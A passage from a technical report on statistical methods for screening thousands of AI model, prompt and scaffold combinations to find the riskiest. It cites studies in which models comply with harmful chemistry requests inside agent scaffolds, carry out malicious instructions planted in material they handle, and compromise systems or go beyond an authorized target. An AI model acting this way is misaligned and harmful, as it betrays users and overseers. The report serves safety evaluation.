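Testing a sample of the discarded configurations helps only partly. If thorough tests of 300 random ones find no dangerous configuration, the evaluator can be 95% confident that at most about 1% of the 10,800, or about 107, are dangerous. If the second stage found 200 dangerous configurations among the 1,200, the first pass could still have discarded 35% of the total, far above an EFER limit of 5%.

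It is safer to use the ranking only to decide which configurations to run first. Elimination still depends on real runs, so any EFER guarantee the procedure has for that order remains valid. The order can matter a lot when the budget is small, as the bi-PASS test with large batches showed.

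## Screening combinations of model, prompt and scaffold for risk

Testing thousands of configurations makes sense only if they behave differently. If a model behaved much the same in every scaffold, an evaluator could test it once and skip the other combinations. Recent results suggest that this shortcut is unsafe. (Many of the papers below call a scaffold a harness.)

The clearest recent example concerns capability. In September 2026, OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, was tested on ARC-AGI-3, in which an agent has to work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores, published on the same day. The model scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard scaffold, which carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep, and 99.9% with a scaffold that preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

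The scaffold also changed how much the model's reasoning effort mattered. Raising the effort from low to maximum lifted the score from 17.5% to 62.7% with the standard scaffold, but only from 98.0% to 98.6% with the other. Someone who varied the effort only with the second scaffold would conclude that it hardly matters. Two months earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described a similar jump for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

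A scaffold that makes an agent better at games may also make it better at harmful tasks, but game scores can't show whether the agent would attempt those harmful tasks.

### Harm scores in different scaffolds

Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026), in *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, measured harmful compliance directly. They sent 50 harmful chemistry requests to four GPT models, first without a scaffold and then inside five scaffolds built for scientific work. A request counted as a success if at least one of three answers was harmful. The table shows how many percentage points each scaffold raised or lowered the model's no-scaffold success rate for undisguised requests.

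| Scaffold | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6-Luna | GPT-6-Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CACTUS | +2 | +4 | +4 | −2 |
| ChemToolAgent | +18 | +4 | 0 | 0 |
| Biomni | +22 | +10 | −2 | 0 |
| STELLA | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| DrugAgent | +70 | +46 | +18 | 0 |

GPT-5.2 complied with 2% of the requests on its own and 72% in the DrugAgent scaffold. The same scaffold made no difference to GPT-6-Luna's compliance. Each of the 50 requests counts for two percentage points, so most of the small differences are probably noise, but the large ones are not.

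The results changed again with an adaptive attacker, which revises its requests in response to the model's answers. It succeeded against GPT-5.5 on 2% of requests without a scaffold and on 38% to 60% with one. But under the same attack, CACTUS lowered the attacker's success rate against GPT-5.2 by 20 percentage points. Lee and colleagues do not know which parts of the scaffolds cause these changes.

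Their measure is also higher than the harm rate of a single run. If every request were equally likely to succeed, a 72% chance of at least one harmful answer in three runs would mean a 35% chance per run. An evaluator has to decide which of the two rates matters before choosing δ.

Bai, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessRisk*, tested a different danger. The user's task is harmless, but some of the material that the agent handles contains a malicious instruction, and the agent fails if it carries that instruction out. They ran 128 such cases three times for each of 14 combinations of model and scaffold. Failure rates ranged from 12.6% to 80.9%. Four models ran in all three scaffolds, with these failure rates:

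| Model | Nanobot | Hermes | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 12.6% | 23.8% | 54.7% |
| MiniMax M3 | 26.8% | 14.8% | 31.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 37.3% | 65.4% | 54.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 55.2% | 65.6% | 80.9% |

GLM-5.2 was the safest of the four models in Nanobot, while MiniMax M3 was the safest in the other two scaffolds. The three repetitions differed by only a few points, far less than GLM-5.2's 42-point spread. An additive model would still have identified the riskiest pair here, since Kimi K2.6 and OpenClaw have the highest averages. It would have worked less well on the chemistry results, where DrugAgent is dangerous with one model and harmless with another.

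*Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) runs seven models in one shared scaffold and three of them again in their providers' own products, which helps separate the influence of the model from that of the scaffold.

*Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) cites the largest reported effect, which is also the least certain. It comes from preliminary experiments by OpenAI on how readily its models compromise systems outside their assigned task. The measured rate could fall more than 100-fold when OpenAI replaced its research set-up with the scaffold and system prompt it uses in production. The figure is OpenAI's own, comes from a single evaluation, and combines the effects of two changes. Still, it suggests that testing only a research version could badly misstate the product's risk, in either direction.

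### Equal testing for every configuration

Lee and colleagues, Bai and colleagues, Gringras and *HarnessSafe* (2026) all gave every configuration the same planned tests. *HarnessSafe* ran 328 cases once for each combination of model and scaffold. None of the four studies used a formal selection procedure, had a rule for dropping configurations early or stated a probability of finding the riskiest one. They had less need of a formal procedure because they aimed to compare configurations, and the longest list had only 24 combinations of model and scaffold.

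Even with only 14 combinations, a selection procedure could have saved runs. Suppose the failure rates in *HarnessRisk* are the true ones and an evaluator uses APS to find the riskiest combination, with α = 0.05 and δ = 0.05. By the formula given earlier, APS would eliminate GLM-5.2 in Nanobot after about 36 runs instead of the 384 it received. GPT-5.5 in OpenClaw, which failed 75.6% of the time, would need about 424 runs to separate it from Kimi K2.6 at 80.9%. The total would be roughly 2,100 runs instead of 5,376. This estimate treats every run as an independent draw from the 128 cases. The evaluator would also get much less precise failure rates for the safer combinations.

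### A plan for 12,000 configurations

The earlier list of 10 models, 30 prompts, 8 scaffolds and 5 tool settings gives 12,000 configurations. Each run scores 1 if the agent does harm and 0 otherwise, so a configuration's mean score is its harm rate p, and the variance of a run is p(1 − p). If one configuration does harm in 30% of its runs and the other 11,999 in 6%, the variances are 0.21 and 0.0564, and the gap D is 0.24.

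With α = 0.05, the constant in Luo and colleagues' APS rule is a = ln(11,999/0.1), or about 11.70. For δ = 0.05, the expected number of runs before a 6% configuration goes out is about

n = 2a × (0.0564 + 0.21) / (δ(δ + 2D)) = 6.23 / (0.05 × 0.53) = 235.

The triangle for this pair closes only after about 2,490 runs, so early elimination saves over 90% of that maximum. Multiplying 235 by 12,000 gives about 2.8 million runs.

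A more varied list wouldn't need many more runs. Suppose 11,000 configurations have a harm rate of 6%, 900 have 15%, 99 have 25% and one has 30%. Those at 15% would each need about 450 runs and those at 25% about 1,240. The total would rise only to about 3.1 million runs. More than 80% of them would still go to the 6% group, so the total depends mainly on how quickly the rule eliminates the safest configurations.

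The leader contributes most of the noise in those comparisons, 0.21 of the total variance of 0.266, because a 30% harm rate is noisier than a 6% one. If the evaluator knew the leader's harm rate exactly, about 50 runs would be enough to eliminate a 6% configuration. Giving the leader many extra runs would have much the same effect, but APS sends out runs in equal rounds, and its proof doesn't cover such a change. Comparing every configuration with a fixed limit on harm avoids the leader's noise.

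### What the runs would cost

Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, lists the price of GPT-6 Astra as $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens (a token is a word or part of one). At those prices, a written question with 1,000 input tokens and 400 output tokens would cost $0.03. An agent run that takes in 100,000 tokens and produces 10,000 would cost $1.50.

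More elaborate scaffolds can cost far more. Gertler and colleagues describe a comparison in which the same model received the same request to build a computer game. A single agent took 20 minutes and $9 to produce a broken game, while a team of agents took six hours and $200 to produce a working one. At $9 and 20 minutes a run, the screening would cost $25 million and take 1,000 workers about 39 days. At $200 and six hours a run, it would cost $564 million and take almost two years.

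The table compares this plan with plans that need fewer runs for the same list, where one configuration is at 30% and the rest are at 6%. The text below explains the last three plans.

| Plan | Total runs | At $0.03 | At $1.50 | At $9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APS, δ = 0.05 | 2.8 million | $85,000 | $4.2 million | $25 million |
| APS, δ = 0.10 | 1.3 million | $39,000 | $1.9 million | $12 million |
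| APS, δ = 0.20 | 550,000 | $16,000 | $820,000 | $4.9 million |
| Fixed budget, two steps | 500,000 | $15,000 | $750,000 | $4.5 million |
| Retained set, 95% for each dangerous configuration | 600,000 | $18,000 | $900,000 | $5.4 million |
| Retained set, 95% for all of them together | 2.4 million | $72,000 | $3.6 million | $22 million |

Raising δ from 0.05 to 0.10 cuts the number of runs by a little more than half, and raising it to 0.20 cuts it by four fifths. The guarantee still applies in this example because the leader is 24 points ahead, but with δ = 0.20 it would not apply if the lead were only 15 points.

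In the fixed-budget plan, the evaluator first runs every configuration 40 times and keeps those with at least seven harmful runs, which leaves about 110. The evaluator then runs each of these 200 more times and selects the one with the highest score on the new runs alone. The 30% configuration passes the first step 97.6% of the time and is then almost certain to be selected. Equal allocation would use 600,000 runs, 50 for each configuration, and find it about 86% of the time.

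This plan needs less than a fifth of APS's runs because it is tailored to a very dangerous configuration. If the riskiest configuration had a harm rate of 12% instead of 30%, it would pass the first step only 20% of the time. The evaluator doesn't know the true rates in advance, so the 97.6% calculated for this one example is not a guarantee.

To build a retained set, the evaluator first decides what counts as dangerous, say a harm rate of 20% or more. The evaluator runs each configuration 50 times and drops it if five or fewer runs cause harm. A configuration at the 20% limit has a 95% chance of staying, and a more dangerous one has a higher chance. About 930 of the configurations with a 6% harm rate also stay, and the evaluator would have to test them further.

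Keeping every dangerous configuration with 95% confidence is harder, because the Bonferroni correction again limits the chance of wrongly dropping each one to about 1 in 240,000. A 20% configuration has a 1 in 70,000 chance of doing no harm in 50 runs, so the evaluator could not drop a configuration even if all 50 of its runs were harmless. With 200 runs each, the evaluator can drop a configuration with up to 16 harmful runs. The retained set then contains about 1,130 of the 6% configurations, slightly more than before, and the screening takes four times as many runs.

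### When harm is rare

The calculations for APS use the true variances, but the procedure has to estimate them. With yes-or-no scores and few runs, the estimates can be useless. For example, a configuration with a 5% harm rate shows no harm in 10 runs with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. All ten scores are then zero, which makes the sample variance zero.

APS divides by the estimated variance of the difference between two means. If neither configuration has done harm, this estimate is zero and the calculation is undefined. With a first stage of 10 runs, about 54% of the configurations that do harm in 6% of runs would have no harmful runs. At the first comparison, APS would divide by zero for about 21 million of the 72 million pairs. A program might stop with an error or skip these pairs without warning.

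A less obvious failure follows if only one of the two has a clean record. APS then treats that configuration's harm rate as known to be exactly zero. Suppose the riskiest configuration has a harm rate of 6% and many others have 1%, so that it leads by exactly δ. After n runs without harm, it faces a rival with a single harmful run in n. The rival's mean is 1/n and its sample variance is also 1/n, so τ = n² and τ times the difference is −n. APS eliminates the riskier configuration once

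n + 0.025n² > 233.9,

which happens at n = 79. One harmful run in 79 against none is very weak evidence. With the true variances, the rule would not be close to a decision.

The 6% configuration has about a 0.75% chance of producing no harmful runs in 79. By then, about a third of the 1% configurations have exactly one harmful run, so if the 6% configuration has none, one of them is almost certain to eliminate it. The resulting probability of error is about 1,800 times what the rule allows for a single rival, though still below the 5% allowed in total. APS's guarantee holds only in the limit of a long first stage, so it does not rule out such errors.

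Some current tests find harm rates below 5%. The lowest attack success rate in *HarnessSafe* was 1.27%, for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code. If the true rate were the same, 10 runs would show no harm 88% of the time, and 100 runs would show none 28% of the time. On its page about GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without production safeguards, went beyond the authorized target in 48% of cases, while Astra did so in 0%. The strength of this evidence about Astra depends on the number of cases. With 100 independent cases, a true rate of up to about 3% would be compatible with the 0% result at 95% confidence.

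A longer first stage leaves fewer configurations with no recorded harm, but it uses up much of the budget. At 100 runs each, 12,000 configurations take 1.2 million runs before the first comparison. Batching is of limited help, because a batch of 30 runs at a 5% harm rate still has a 21% chance of showing no harm.

Another solution is to replace the variance estimate for every configuration with 0.25, the largest variance a score between 0 and 1 can have. Averages of such scores satisfy the same exponential error bounds as averages of normal scores with that variance. The sharper bound behind APS's factor of 2 no longer applies, so a becomes ln(11,999/0.05), or 12.39. A standard inequality for random sums then limits the error without assuming normal scores, provided that runs are independent and the rule compares equal numbers of runs in the order they started.

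Eliminating a 6% configuration then takes about 467 runs instead of 235, which brings the total to 5.6 million runs. The retained-set plans avoid the problem with fewer runs because they use exact probabilities for the number of harmful runs and need no variance estimate.

### Mistakes that all configurations share

So far, this section has assumed that each score correctly records whether the agent did harm. In practice, a language model often makes that judgement. Lee and colleagues used GPT-5.5, one of the models they tested, for all three of their judges. Bai and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to grade every run.

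A grader's errors do limited damage if its error rates are the same for every configuration. Suppose it misses 10% of harmful runs and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. A configuration that is truly harmful in 6% of runs then appears harmful in 10.1%, and one that is truly harmful in 30% appears harmful in 30.5%. The order is still right, but the gap shrinks from 24 points to about 20.

But the grader's error may depend on the scaffold, for example because one scaffold produces long technical reports that look dangerous. If the grader wrongly flags 30% of harmless runs from that scaffold, a configuration using it with a true harm rate of 6% appears to have a rate of 33.6%. It then ranks above the configuration that is actually riskiest, and more runs make this wrong selection more certain.

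Gringras shows how much the scoring can matter. He used a language model to judge whether answers were refusals, and a simple keyword search would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of his five exploratory findings. Elsewhere in the project, a programming error in the scoring produced a false gap of 48 points, which he found by reading the raw answers next to their scores. An evaluator with 12,000 configurations could read a random sample of answers from each scaffold in the same way and have another grader, or a person, check the finalists.

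Graders can also change during a long test. When Gringras rescored some answers with the same judge, he checked it against 10,870 earlier labels, and 98.3% matched. The 1.7% disagreement is small compared with a δ of 0.05, unless it is concentrated in a few configurations.

### Rate limits and updates by the provider

Evaluators usually reach commercial models over the internet, and providers limit how many calls a customer can make per minute. If each of 2.8 million runs needs 30 calls and the limit is 2,000 calls a minute, the screening takes at least 29 days, however many workers the evaluator has. Luo and colleagues designed their procedures for personal computers and servers. They left cloud computing over the internet to future work, because delayed or lost messages may affect the procedures' validity.

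Failed calls can also lower the measured harm rate. Suppose each call has a 1% chance of failing and ending the run. A harmless run with five calls then finishes 95% of the time, but a harmful run with 60 calls finishes only 55% of the time. A true harm rate of 30% appears as 20% among completed runs, or as 16% if the evaluator counts failed runs as harmless. Time-outs cause the same bias. Waiting and repeating the failed call within the same run avoids it, as long as the wait doesn't count towards the agent's time limit.

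The provider may also update the model during a month of testing. Selection procedures assume that every candidate has one fixed mean. If an update makes a model more dangerous after APS has eliminated most of its configurations, the procedure will never retest those configurations. For the ones that remain, it averages results from before and after the update, and the average may be wrong for both versions of the model.

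Gringras had to exclude 2,000 answers because the provider's service had returned them from Gemini 2.5 Pro instead of Gemini 3 Pro. Each model gave that many answers in his whole sycophancy test, which had 500 questions in four set-ups. Gertler and colleagues point out that scaffolds can also change between releases, between runs, and even within a run when agents edit their own tools. They propose recording the exact version of the model and scaffold, including any changes during the run.

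To catch unannounced changes by the provider, an evaluator could run one reference configuration per model 200 times a day. For a reference with a harm rate of 30%, the difference between two days' measured rates has a standard error of about 4.6 points, so a jump of 15 points would stand out. For 10 models over 29 days, this takes 58,000 runs, or about 2% of the plan. If a reference's harm rate jumps, the evaluator should restart that model's configurations, including those already eliminated.

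### Why the winner needs fresh runs

Even if nothing changes during the test, the winner's score is usually too high, because the winner is the configuration with the highest sample mean, and good luck helps a configuration get the highest mean.

The effect is largest when many configurations are nearly equal. Suppose all 12,000 have a true harm rate of 6% and each gets 50 runs. The average configuration does harm in three of its runs, but the highest count averages about 11.2. The evaluator would report a "riskiest configuration" with a harm rate of about 22%, almost four times the true value. With 14 configurations, the highest observed rate would average about 12%. A developer who tests more combinations could therefore seem to have a more dangerous model, even though every combination is equally safe.

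Sequential procedures also tend to overestimate the harm rate of the configuration they select. If 100 configurations each have a true harm rate of 30% and are run 235 times, the highest observed rate is about 37.5% on average. The bias is smaller when one configuration is clearly more harmful than the rest, because it would rank first without much luck. But the evaluator can't tell from the top score alone whether the configuration is a clear leader or was lucky.

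Running the winner again and reporting only the new results avoids this bias, because the new runs played no part in the selection. About 320 runs are enough to estimate a harm rate of 30% to within 5 points with 95% confidence. At $1.50 each, they cost about $480, compared with $4.2 million for the search. The evaluator should fix the number of new runs in advance, since stopping when the result looks convincing would bring back the bias.

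The 384 runs of each configuration in *HarnessRisk* cover only 128 cases, so a configuration may rank first because a few of those cases happen to suit it. Rerunning the same cases measures the harm rate on them more precisely but doesn't correct for this. An evaluator who wants to know how a configuration behaves on harmful tasks in general needs new tasks as well as new runs.

### Configurations missing from the list

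All the guarantees cover only the candidates on the list. A PCS of 95% means that the procedure has a 95% chance of finding the riskiest of 12,000 listed configurations, but a configuration left off the list could be riskier. Zhao and Eckman state the same limit for their screening method, which cannot rule out a candidate that the user has not run.

Leaving out one scaffold can change the conclusion. When Lee and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 with direct requests, the compliance rate was 72% in DrugAgent but at most 4% on its own, in CACTUS or in STELLA. Had they left out DrugAgent, the highest rate they found would have been 4%, and no number of extra runs on the other three configurations would have revealed the 72%.

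The missing option may also be a phrase in a prompt. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes tests of GPT-4o after fine-tuning on data that included insecure code. The researchers asked ordinary questions with and without a programming context, and all three programming contexts raised the rate of misaligned answers. An evaluator whose 30 prompts contained no such context would have underestimated the problem, even after measuring every prompt perfectly.

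If the 12,000 configurations were a random sample from a larger, well-defined collection, the evaluator could estimate how many of the untested ones are dangerous. For example, if the collection held a million configurations and none of the 12,000 proved dangerous, the evaluator could conclude with 95% confidence that at most about 250 of the million are dangerous, assuming that the tests miss none. But evaluators usually build their lists from options they already know, and attackers deliberately look for the rare dangerous ones.

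An adaptive attacker chooses each message after reading the last answer, so a list of fixed prompts cannot represent it. The evaluator can instead include the attack program as one of the options, with its version and number of attempts fixed. The guarantee then covers that program but not a better one.

Lee and colleagues recommend repeating safety tests whenever the model, instructions, tools or the logic connecting them change. Each change adds new configurations to the list. An evaluator looking for a single winner must compare these with the old winner, and the original error allowance does not cover this extra round. A fixed limit on the harm rate makes updating easier, because the evaluator can test each new configuration without retesting the others. However, guaranteeing that no dangerous configuration is ever missed still requires reserving part of the error allowance for later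 additions.
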